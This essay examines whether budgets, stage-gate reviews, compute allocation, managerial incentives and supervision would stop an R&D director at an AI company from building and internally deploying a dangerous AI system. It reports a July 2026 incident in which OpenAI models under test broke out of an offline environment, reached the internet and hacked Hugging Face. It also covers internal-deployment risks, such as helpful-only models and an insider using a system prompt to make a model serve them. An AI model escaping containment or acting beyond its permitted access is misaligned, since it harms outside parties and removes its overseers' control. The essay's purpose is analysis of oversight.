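# What would stop an R&amp;D director from pursuing dangerous research inside a corporation

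## The question and who decides inside a corporation

Most large technology companies have a research and development (R&D) department headed by a director, who ranks below the chief executive and above the research teams. The director proposes lines of work, divides staff and equipment among them, and reports the results to senior management. Most of the work follows the company's plans, but some may follow the director's own interests. A personal research programme is a line of research that continues because the director wants it, whether or not the company has chosen it.

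People outside a company usually have no reason to care if an R&D director pursues research the company has not asked for. They do if the company trains AI models and the director wants to build and use a very powerful AI system that it has not asked for. The director might expect the system to cure diseases, or want to be first, or want the influence it would bring. These motives matter less than whether the director can put the system to use without needing anyone else's consent (unilateral deployment), because a great deal would then depend on one person's judgement.

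One common answer is that ordinary business pressures would make it impossible for a director to pursue dangerous research in a real company, so nobody needs to design a safeguard. Research on this scale is expensive, and the finance department wants to know what the money buys. Shareholders want a return, and rivals keep shipping products in the meantime. Other managers want the same engineers and machines, so they have good reason to point out that a colleague is wasting them.

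Ordinary corporate pressures come from cost, delay, lost sales and embarrassment, not from danger itself. Suppose a company is choosing between a safe system that needs four years and has no obvious customer, and a dangerous one that will be ready in nine months and halve its engineering costs. Under these pressures, the company will reject the safe system and fund the dangerous one. When the same pressures lead it to cancel a dangerous project, the reason is that the project was also slow or expensive, and the next dangerous project may be neither.

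That reply is weaker than it looks. A check that stops dangerous projects only by accident can still be reliable if dangerous projects are always expensive, and powerful AI systems have so far been very expensive to train. So the dispute is about how often a dangerous project is cheap, quick or profitable enough to be approved.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at two frontier AI companies, which train some of the world's most capable AI models. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed an AI attack that July on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times'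 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Neither piece of evidence proves much, because Mills's sources are anonymous and describe a fear about what executives will do, and Bonta's charge is one side of a lawsuit. The companies can also point to times they delayed their own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. But these are the companies' own accounts, and OpenAI tightened its requirements only after the July attack.

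### The chain of authority

In Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes the board of directors responsible for managing the company's business and affairs, either itself or by directing others. A company's founding certificate can assign these powers differently. Board members are "directors" in law, but they are not R&D directors, who are employees.

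Shareholders elect the board. Delaware's state guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains that some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval, but that business decisions generally belong to the board. A law text on OpenCasebook also states that shareholders do not run the business. A shareholder who hears about the R&D director's project can complain, sell the shares or vote against board members at the next election, but cannot order the project closed.

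The board appoints a chief executive, who gives the R&D director a budget and a remit. The director then assigns work to team leaders and staff. At each level, people hold power that someone above them granted and can take back. Board members do not pick experiments, but Delaware law gives them a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up and heed a system that reports serious risks to them. Formal authority over a project, the right to decide under the organisation's rules, can differ from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and often lies with whoever knows most about the project.

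*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983), the classic account of why companies divide authority over decisions, splits a decision into four steps: proposing a course of action (initiation), choosing which proposals go ahead (ratification), carrying them out (implementation), and checking the results (monitoring). It argues that when the people who make decisions do not bear the financial risk, organisations keep ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation. In research, the R&D director proposes a project and carries it out, while the chief executive or the board approves and monitors it. A director who deploys a system unilaterally therefore takes over approval and monitoring as well.

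This protection is narrower than the optimistic view needs. Fama and Jensen were concerned with managers who spend other people's money badly. A superior who ratifies projects to prevent this asks whether they are good for the owners, and considers harm to people outside the company only to the extent that the owners would end up paying for it.

### What the director needs

To get from an idea to a running system, the director needs four things:

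- Money and compute, the computing power that a company allots to training, experiments and running models.
- People who cooperate. Engineers have to prepare data, write the training code and keep the machines working, and they have to do it without refusing or raising the alarm.
- Superiors who consent or do not notice. Either will do.
- Access to run the finished system. Training produces model weights, the numbers that a model has learned, and whoever holds them can run the model, given enough compute. A director without the weights, or without permission to run them on the company's machines, has built something they cannot use.

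Each pressure or safeguard in the dispute, if it works, takes away one of four things the director needs. A budget round can take away the compute. An engineer who walks out or talks to a regulator takes away cooperation. A review committee or an auditor makes the research harder for superiors to overlook. A rule that two people must approve any use of the weights takes away access. To assess a supposed obstacle, one can ask which of the four it removes and whether the director could get it another way.

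The director also starts with a budget, a pool of compute and a staff who are used to doing what the director asks. An outsider with the same ambition would have to acquire all of that first.

### Internal deployment

Customers are not on that list. The director can run the system inside the company and never sell it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment can precede a public release or replace it.

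*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by what the model does instead of who can use it. It counts any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. This definition covers a real risk, since a model on general sale may have much wider permissions inside the company. The narrower definition, which counts only models unavailable outside the company, is enough for the director's project because nobody outside has the system.

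Stix and colleagues describe a range of access to the system inside a company, from everyone, through selected teams, to a few leaders or even the chief executive alone. The director's plan is at the restricted end of this range. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse the system, but also the number who could object.

An insider may also have access to a more compliant model than any customer gets. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that frontier AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models for research, which comply with any request, including those the public version would refuse. Internal systems may also be able to change experimental code or launch training runs, and an employee with the right permissions could redirect such a system toward harmful ends. According to Stix and colleagues, an employee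 who controls the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request, could simply tell the model to always act in that employee's interest. They acknowledge that much of their account is inference, because companies publish little about what their internal systems can access.

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. By November 2026, according to Mills, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models only for internal use. If a company did that, a safety check tied to public release would never happen.

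The evaluation organisation METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that a check at release comes too late. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys catch problems in time when done before sale, because the main risk falls on the buyer. A powerful AI model, however, can harm outsiders before its release. Thieves may steal the weights, a few employees may use the model for their own ends, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly as early as training. METR adds that a company can withdraw a public product or stop using a model internally, but somebody can still steal the weights as long as they exist.

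METR wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also wants them to keep testing before release, which still catches misuse by customers.

The July 2026 attack supports METR's worry about models that misbehave before release. The Los Angeles Times recounts that OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment, connected to the internet and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not released these models. The attack neither strengthens nor weakens the worry about insiders, because it happened during tests that OpenAI had chosen to run, not through a director's private plans.

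OpenAI has since moved its own checks earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the activity is safe enough to proceed. The company now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the outcome, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. Such a review can help restrain an R&D director only if someone submits the director's project for review.

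Outsiders are poorly placed to notice if nobody inside the company stops dangerous research. Kwon and Casper observe that an internal system generates none of the user reports, press coverage, or scrutiny from researchers and competitors that a public product does. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before testing begins. Legal coverage is also patchy. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all.

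### Refused, approved or never reviewed

People who disagree about whether a corporation would stop the director often have different events in mind.

In one case, the director asks and a superior refuses. The refusal may not hold, because employees sometimes carry on without management's consent, which the management literature calls bootlegging, and a director has more means of doing so than a junior researcher. The effect of a refusal also depends on what the superior refused. Declining to release a system is a much smaller step than declining to build or use it. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

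In another case, the company approves the project despite its danger. It may expect a profit or fear that a rival will get there sooner, and the director may or may not have been frank about the risks. The director's personal research programme becomes company policy. The director does not need to hide the project, and approval brings a budget, staff and access. California alleges something similar in its complaint, claiming that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with exploitable flaws.

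Dangerous research can also go ahead without anyone deciding to pursue it. A project can begin as a small experiment inside a general research budget and grow from there, without a superior ever seeing a proposal to build something dangerous. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems tend to change continuously, because staff can keep retraining them and connecting them to other systems without a launch date at which someone would have to review them.

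These situations need different remedies. A refusal has to be enforced, for instance by controlling the compute and the weights. To block a dangerous project that the company wants, somebody with no stake in the profit must have the power to say no. Somebody has to find an unreviewed project. Anyone who judges corporations by their records will see more of the dangerous work they stopped than of the dangerous work they never examined, because a cancelled project usually leaves a memo or a committee minute, while an unreviewed one leaves no decision to record.

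## How a research project wins money and computing power

If the R&D director asks permission, the project goes through the company's process for choosing between projects. Many industrial companies use a version of stage-gate, which the management scholar Robert Cooper described in *Stage-Gate Systems* (1990). A project runs in stages that grow more expensive, and before each stage senior managers hold a meeting, called a gate, to decide whether to pay for that stage.

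The project begins as a short proposal. If managers like it, they fund a quick look at the market and the technology, which occupies a few people for a few weeks. The team then writes a business case that estimates cost, sales and likely technical problems. Engineers build, test and launch the product only after that. At each review between stages, called a gate, the team presents the results that managers asked for at the previous one. The managers then continue the project, cancel it, put it on hold or send it back for more work.

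Cooper's gatekeepers kill a project if it fails any one of their yes-or-no conditions. They also score it on criteria such as strategic fit, advantage over competing products, technical feasibility, and expected reward compared with financial risk. They then rank it against other projects, because a project that clears every threshold can still lose its engineers to a better one.

Cooper's handbook *Winning at New Products* includes compliance with the company's safety, environmental and legal policies among the yes-or-no conditions a project must meet. A chemical company with a century of accidents behind it has detailed policies to check a proposal against, but a company building a new kind of AI system may have no policy that the project could break, in which case the managers mark the condition as met.

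Gates also stop fewer projects than they are meant to. Cooper himself complained in a 2008 review of stage-gate that many companies rarely cancel a project at a gate. Once a project has staff and a budget, managers check its progress and let it continue. The gatekeepers are usually the heads of the departments whose people and money the project needs, so the R&D director may well be one of them.

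### What the project is worth, and to whom

For the financial part of the case, companies commonly calculate net present value (NPV). A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today, because the company could have invested today's dollar in the meantime. Accountants therefore shrink each future sum by a yearly discount rate, r:

NPV = −I + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + …

Here I is the initial investment, C₁ is the net cash expected after one year, C₂ after two, and so on. When the outcome is uncertain, each C is the average of the possible amounts, weighted by their probabilities. A positive NPV means the company expects to earn more from the project than from investing the same money elsewhere at rate r.

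Suppose the director asks for $200m to build a system with a 10% chance of earning $5bn and a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs society $100bn. The company would bear $5bn of that cost in damages, fines and lost business, and other people would bear the rest. Suppose also that everything happens soon enough to ignore discounting.

| | Company, $5bn prize | Society, $5bn prize | Company, $1bn prize |
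|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prize | +$500m | +$500m | +$100m |
| Cost of the project | −$200m | −$200m | −$200m |
| Expected loss from an accident | −$50m | −$1,000m | −$50m |
| Net | +$250m | −$700m | −$150m |

The company approves the project with the $5bn prize, although the expected loss to society, including the company, is $700m. It refuses the project with the $1bn prize, which would lose $100m on average even if an accident were impossible. Since the company would have refused a safe version too, its refusal is not evidence that ordinary budgeting keeps dangerous research in check.

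The company responds only weakly to danger. With the $5bn prize, an accident would have to be six times as likely for the company to only break even, and at that point society would expect to lose $5.7bn. The company would also refuse the original project if it had to pay more than $30bn of the damage from an accident.

Some companies have promised to count harm to others. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In the example, a board would refuse the project if it counted each dollar of other people's losses as a little over 25 cents of the company's own. But the duty to balance interests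 does not set that weight, and a board could honestly choose a lower one.

Competition from other projects inside the company would not necessarily stop the director either. A project that costs $200m and is certain to return $400m has an NPV of $200m, so it ranks below the director's. Delay is more likely to stop the director's plan. If the $5bn arrived only after five years and the company discounted at 20% a year, it would be worth about $2bn today. The company would then turn the project down, even though the chance of an accident would be the same.

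Staged funding can raise a project's value, because the company can stop partway. The right to stop is called an abandonment option, and it is worth the money the company expects to save or recover by dropping projects that go badly. Suppose the director's $200m is split into $50m for a pilot and $150m for a main phase, and the pilot has a 60% chance of showing that the idea cannot work. Stopping at that point would save $150m, so the expected saving is $90m. This raises the project's NPV from $250m to $340m, which gives managers more reason to start it.

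If only an idea that works can bring either the prize or the accident, a successful pilot raises the chance of the prize from 10% to 25% and the chance of an accident from 1% to 2.5%. The company can't recover the first $50m, which it has already spent. Continuing now has an expected gain of $975m for the company and an expected loss of $1.4bn for society. Stopping would make financial sense only if the managers at this gate put the chance of an accident above 22%.

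That result depends on the danger coming from success. A system that half works can also do damage, in which case stopping early would remove some of the risk. Managers could also use the gate to test for danger directly, provided they agreed beforehand which result would end the project. Otherwise they will be judging the hazard just when the project has become much more valuable to them.

### Who gets the compute

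At a frontier AI company, much of the director's $200m would go on compute. Researchers need it for experiments, mostly small runs to test ideas, and for the large training runs that produce new models. The company also needs compute to run those models for customers and for its own employees, who increasingly use them to do research.

Anthropic spent $8.95bn on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It spent $2.38bn of that on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93bn went on training, research and internal use of the company's Claude models, and up to $640m on free access for the public.

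OpenAI's accounts for 2025 suggest a similar balance. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, based on leaked financial documents, that the company spent $19.18bn on R&D. Its cost of revenue, which is probably mostly for running models for customers, was $7.5bn. These categories are rougher than Anthropic's because R&D spending also includes salaries.

The director's request is small by these standards. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433m for all of 2023 and nearly $10bn for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $200m project would have equalled almost half of the 2023 total, but less than two days' spending in the third quarter of 2026. It would have been about 1% of OpenAI's R&D budget for 2025.

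Developing a research idea also takes more compute than it used to, though the requirement appears to be growing more slowly than companies' compute budgets. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 improvements to pretraining, the first and largest phase of training a language model, that were used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the requirement doubled each year. According to You's figures, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If both trends hold, developing one such idea will take a smaller share of each company's compute every year.

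Barnett counted techniques, but the director in this dispute wants a working system. That may require a large training run, which occupies many machines for a long time and is hard to fit into a spare allocation. Experiments are easier to fit. Epoch AI, the research institute that published You's figures, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that the final training runs of released models took only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A personal research programme could make a lot of progress within the rest of that compute before it needed a large training run of its own.

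Companies say little about who settles disputes over compute. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but, according to Tom's Hardware, does not disclose how the company decides the split. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave more detail in an October 2025 podcast interview. He said that senior leaders, including the chief executive, decide how to split compute between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share, and a small operations team moves machines between projects.

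Under an arrangement like OpenAI's, the R&D director may be one of the people who settle disputes over compute. A team leader has to convince the director to provide compute for a risky idea. The director can pursue the same idea without extra money by taking compute from other research teams, though they may complain to the chief executive. The chief executive becomes a real obstacle when the project needs more than the research teams' share of compute, or a run so large that everyone has to plan around it.

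Research projects compete with customers for the same machines. Anthropic says that demand regularly exceeds its compute, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that the company has to book much of its capacity years ahead. In the short run, then, the director's experiment often uses machines that could have served paying customers. A company can buy extra capacity at short notice, but it costs more. OpenAI did so in 2025 when demand for its products exceeded expectations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

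The finance department has reason to watch these bills. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express, and 58% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Such cost pressure can end projects. OpenAI shut down its video model, Sora, in 2026 and narrowed its focus to core products. Jacobs links this to the cost of building and running AI systems.

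Yet the companies mostly respond to rising costs by planning to spend more. In February 2026, OpenAI forecast that training and running its models would cost $665bn through 2030, including nearly $440bn for training, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) found that the compute target OpenAI gave investors rose by more than 40% between February and July. A director whose project promises a better model is asking for money from a very large budget that investors have already agreed to.

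A system meant only for internal use can win compute too. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. In April it passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock pay. Anthropic told investors that it believes using compute internally speeds up development and strengthens its lead. A director could make the same argument for an internal deployment, and superiors who accept it in general would find it awkward to reject that deployment for lack of sales.

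Companies have sometimes delayed training runs they could afford because of the danger. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's filing also mentions a training delay over security, at a time when demand for Claude was growing. This is better evidence for the optimistic view than the cancellation of a product like Sora, because the delay was a response to the risk itself. But a company that delays training to improve security can still train the model later.

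### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's leaders were two of OpenAI's most senior researchers, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who was also a co-founder and the chief scientist.

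Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

Even as written, OpenAI's promise was weaker than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the compute secured by July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed while the company kept buying more. If compute grew threefold a year, the rate You gives for OpenAI's spending, that amount would fall from 20% of the total to under 7% after one year and about 2% after two. OpenAI had also not said publicly how anyone would measure the share, or who could insist on it when a product team wanted the same machines.

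Sutskever's superiors denied him compute for research that he wanted, even though he was chief scientist and the company had publicly endorsed the work. Superiors could presumably deny compute to an R&D director's dangerous project as well. But Sutskever's case was unusual, because he had joined the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The research that was denied compute was also meant to make AI safer. It had no product to sell, a disadvantage that a dangerous but lucrative project would not share.

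Anthropic has published a comparable figure, reporting that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company calls the figure conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability. One week is a small sample, and outsiders can't tell from it how the company would treat a safety team that asked for more compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring compute allocation as one of three ways for the public to track what AI companies are doing. Regular figures would at least show if safety's share was shrinking, which nobody outside OpenAI could see in 2023.

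### What managers gain by saying yes or no

A particular manager approves or refuses the director's project, although the calculations so far treat the company as if it made decisions by itself. Economists have worked out in some detail how the manager's salary, reputation and any hopes of a better job affect the choice.

Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999) begins with a manager whose ability nobody, including the manager, knows for certain. Each result depends on ability, effort and luck. Employers watch the results, revise their estimate of the manager's ability, and pay accordingly. This gives managers a reason to work hard even without a bonus, especially early in their careers, when a good result changes the estimate most.

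Some managers are also timid because a bold project reveals something about the judgement of whoever approved it, which affects that person's future pay. Good and bad surprises balance out, so the manager gains nothing on average, and one who dislikes risk will prefer projects that reveal little. The director's project has a nine in ten chance of failing, so a cautious superior who expects to be judged on it has good reason to refuse, whatever the company stands to gain.

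Protection from failure reverses this. In *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* (1986), Holmström and Joan Ricart i Costa argued that a manager whose pay can rise after a success but cannot fall after a failure will want to invest too much. Companies respond by rationing capital, which is one reason they impose budgets even on projects that look profitable. A superior with this protection would back the director, and a fixed budget might be the only obstacle.

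A manager's odds also depend on how many projects they approve. A manager who approves one project like the director's will probably have to explain a failure. One who approves ten, with independent outcomes, has about a 65% chance of at least one $5bn success and less than a 10% chance of an accident. If an accident does happen, the manager can lose a job and a reputation but not $100bn, so beyond a certain point the size of the accident doesn't change the manager's own calculation.

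Pay can also distract managers from danger without making them bolder. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a company pays a bonus for the easily measured tasks, people spend less time on the others. The company may do better to pay a flat salary or give the hard-to-measure tasks to someone else.

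Suppose the director's superior earns a bonus for launching models on schedule. The company can count launches, but it has no good measure of accidents avoided. Questioning the director's safety assumptions earns the superior nothing and may delay a launch. The superior would back a project that promised a faster launch and block one that took engineers away from it. Holmström and Milgrom's remedy would be to assign the safety question to someone whose pay doesn't depend on launches.

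Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) describes managers who care about both the current share price and the company's long-term value. They can raise this year's profits by giving up investments that would have paid more later. Investors expect this and allow for it when they value the shares, so they aren't misled. But a manager who stopped would look worse than the rest, so everyone continues and the company loses good investments.

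A manager under this pressure would probably block the director if the $200m came out of this year's profits and the $5bn was many years away. The same manager would favour a system that could cut engineering costs within two quarters. Stein's mechanism therefore works against slow research, whether dangerous or safe, including careful testing. The stock market may put less pressure on managers than this assumes, and frontier AI companies have so far persuaded investors to accept very large losses.

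Companies that want original research try to undo this timidity. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso compared an employee's choice to use a method known to work with the choice to try a new one that will probably fail but may turn out much better. Ordinary pay for performance encourages the known method. Manso found that a company that wants people to explore should tolerate early failure, or even reward it, and pay well for long-term success. It should also give people job security and tell them quickly how they are doing.

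There is some evidence that tolerating early failure and rewarding later success encourages innovation. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Florian Ederer and Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand. Participants who earned a share of the profits only from the second half of the game explored more, and were more likely to find the best strategy, than those who earned a share throughout. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso studied life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure and gives researchers years to produce results. These scientists published more highly cited papers than similar scientists on conventional government grants, but also more papers that received little attention.

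Of these incentives, Manso's favour the director most. A superior who has promised not to punish early failure will keep funding a project after a disappointing pilot, and a director with a secure job can continue a personal research programme that a stricter company would have ended. The same terms would help a researcher with a slow and careful safety project. They also make a project easier to stop, because a director who won't be punished for its failure has less reason to hide bad news.

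## What superiors know about a director's work

A superior weighing a 10% chance of a $5bn prize against a 1% chance of an accident will probably get both percentages from the R&D director, who understands the research best and also wants the money. The superior can always refuse, but if they can't judge the research, they may be turning down the company's best project of the year.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate, here the R&D director, choosing among several projects that look identical at the start. For each of them, at least one project would be so bad that neither would pick blindly. The superior has formal authority and can overrule the director.

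The superior and the director then both try to find out what the projects are worth. The superior learns all the values with probability E and the director with probability e; otherwise, each learns nothing. A superior who learns the values picks their own preferred project. If only the director learns them, the superior accepts the director's proposal, because the alternatives are to guess or do nothing. If neither learns them, no project goes ahead.

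The director's choice therefore goes ahead on the director's word alone with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose a busy chief executive works out the value of the research one time in five (E = 0.2), and the director nine times in ten (e = 0.9). The probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the chief executive worked out the value 70% of the time, it would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The company's rules are the same in both cases and give the director no right to decide. If they did, the probability would be 0.9, so a director under an ill-informed chief executive already has most of the control that the formal right would give.

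What each of them can expect to gain depends on how far their interests agree:

Superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − cost of the superior's effort

Director: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − cost of the director's effort

B is the superior's gain from their own favourite project, and b is the director's gain from theirs, which may be prestige, a better career or the pleasure of the work. If the director's favourite goes ahead, the superior gets a fraction α of B on average. If the superior's favourite goes ahead, the director gets a fraction β of b. When α or β is 1, one person's favourite is just as good for the other, and when it is near 0, that project is almost worthless to them.

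These formulas include danger to other people only if the superior cares about it or the company has to pay for it. In the earlier example, the company expected to gain $250m from a project that would cost society $700m. If the chief executive and the director both wanted that $5bn prize, α would be close to 1, meaning that their interests would agree almost perfectly. The chief executive would then have little reason to look into the project further.

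An uninformed superior does not always have to approve a director's proposal. The superior in the model accepts proposals blindly because the director's favourite is never worse for the superior than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole add a case in which one of the possible projects would cause the superior a loss. The superior can then withhold approval until the director shows that the proposal is not that project. The director must show this with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the superior can verify, such as a test that another team can repeat. A director's assurance that a system will behave well does not qualify. The superior must also stand to lose from the bad project and suspect that the director might be proposing it.

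### The price of closer supervision

An obvious remedy is for the superior to learn more. That takes time, and it also gives the director less reason to look for good projects. The director puts in effort up to the point where

(1 − E)b = the cost of a little more effort.

The director's knowledge affects the outcome only if the superior hasn't learned enough to overrule the director. When E, the probability that the superior has learned enough, is 0.7, the director's knowledge matters in three cases out of ten, so the director has much less to gain from the work.

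The figure of 0.27 above leaves this out because it holds e at 0.9. If the director's cost of effort rises with the square of e, a common simplification, raising E from 0.2 to 0.7 cuts e from 0.9 to about 0.34.

| | E = 0.2, e = 0.9 | E = 0.7, e = 0.9 | E = 0.7, e = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior's choice goes ahead | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Director's choice goes ahead | 72% | 27% | 10% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 8% | 3% | 20% |
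| Superior's expected gain if α = 0.5 | 0.56B | 0.84B | 0.75B |
| Superior's expected gain if α = 0.9 | 0.85B | 0.94B | 0.79B |

Close supervision restrains the director even more than the simple calculation implies, since the director's choice now goes ahead only 10% of the time. But in one case out of five, nobody finds a project worth doing. Ignoring the time that closer supervision takes, the superior still gains from it if α is 0.5 but is worse off if α is 0.9. So a company that trusts its R&D director to make money has a commercial reason to supervise the director less closely.

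This drawback arises because nobody knows beforehand which choice is wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with embezzlement and tax fraud, where everyone knows what is forbidden and closer checks simply make people behave better. A company that decided in advance which experiments needed permission could check for those without discouraging other research.

Supervision can also make the director less candid. The director may have early information that would help the superior understand the projects. Sharing it makes the superior more likely to choose well if the director learns nothing, but also more likely to overrule the director. In the model, the director gains from sharing only if β is greater than e. A director with an e of 0.9 would stay quiet unless the superior's favourite project were worth more than 90% as much to the director as the director's own. A director who had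 the final say would always want a better-informed superior, because the superior could advise but not overrule. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this last result would hold if the director also responded to money.

### Why superiors stop looking

Superiors have to divide their attention among everyone who reports to them. In the model, with the same total effort, a superior has an E of 0.7 for each department when overseeing two, but only 0.2 for each when overseeing seven. That drop in E alone would raise the director's chance of deciding from 0.27 to 0.72.

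Aghion and Tirole find that a company does best when it gives superiors somewhat more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise. Employees then show more initiative because they believe that nobody will interfere. A superior's promise to stay away would not have the same effect, because employees would know that the superior could come back at any time.

Superiors also spend less time investigating when a project is urgent. Suppose a new product will earn money only until a better one replaces it, so every month of checking is a month of lost sales. Suppose also that the superior initially has about a one in ten chance per month of working out what the project is worth. Ignoring discounting, if the product has two years before it becomes obsolete, the superior in the model will approve it without checking only if α is above about 0.71. If it has six months, the threshold drops to about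 0.38, so the superior would approve even a project expected to bring in well under half of what the best one would.

Superiors may also pay more attention to research than to routine business. Aghion and Tirole cite the historian Alfred Chandler's account of General Electric in the 1980s. GE's head office left mature businesses to run on budgets and bonuses, but involved itself closely in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. By the same logic, we would expect the chief executive of an AI company to watch the R&D director closely. Some are well equipped to do so. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used to lead research at OpenAI, so his E is presumably far above 0.2, at least for projects he has time to look at.

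### Research that nobody approved

The director in the model always submits a proposal, but many R&D employees in real companies don't. At Ford Motor Company, 45% of the R&D employees surveyed developed projects without a manager's consent between 2018 and 2021, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mining Underground Innovation*.

The researchers interviewed 39 employees at two sites in Germany, then surveyed staff there and in the United Kingdom. They received replies from 929 of 3,703 people (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023). The replies covered 420 unapproved projects and 479 formal ones. Employees with a side project may have been more likely to reply, so 45% could be too high. But even if none of those who didn't reply had such a project, the share would still be about 11%.

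*The nature of underground innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2025) drew on a sample that included support staff, such as administrators and test-track operators, as well as researchers. Ford paid for the research and helped to collect the data.

It is also unclear how much of this work was secret. *Underground innovation*, an account from the researchers' own Utrecht University, describes the same 45% more loosely, as having projects that management had not formally commissioned. Max Mulhuijzen, one of the researchers, says that how much supervisors know is a grey area. Supervisors understand that people who do their assigned work well are happier if they can sometimes work on their own ideas.

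When employees quietly work on their own ideas, many R&D managers regard the projects as harmless and possibly useful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. These managers seem more tolerant than business students, who almost always say no when Criscuolo and ter Wal ask whether they would allow such work. A superior who accepts such a project may know that it exists without knowing what it involves.

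In *Going Underground*, Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal (2014) used a 2010 survey to measure how much time researchers spent on unofficial projects at a large technology company, which they call Neptune. The company required researchers to declare how they spent their time and had managers audit the declarations. The survey was anonymous and went to all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the company's technical career ladder. Of the 408 replies, 238 were complete enough to analyse. These respondents reported having spent an average of 14% of their working time on unofficial projects three years earlier, with individual answers ranging from none to 50%.

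These figures may be too low, because people may under-report such work even in an anonymous survey, and Neptune's researchers feared punishment if senior managers found out. The figures also rely on people's memories of a typical week three years earlier. But they come from a company that tried to account for its researchers' time, which suggests that an audited work plan may not show what people are doing.

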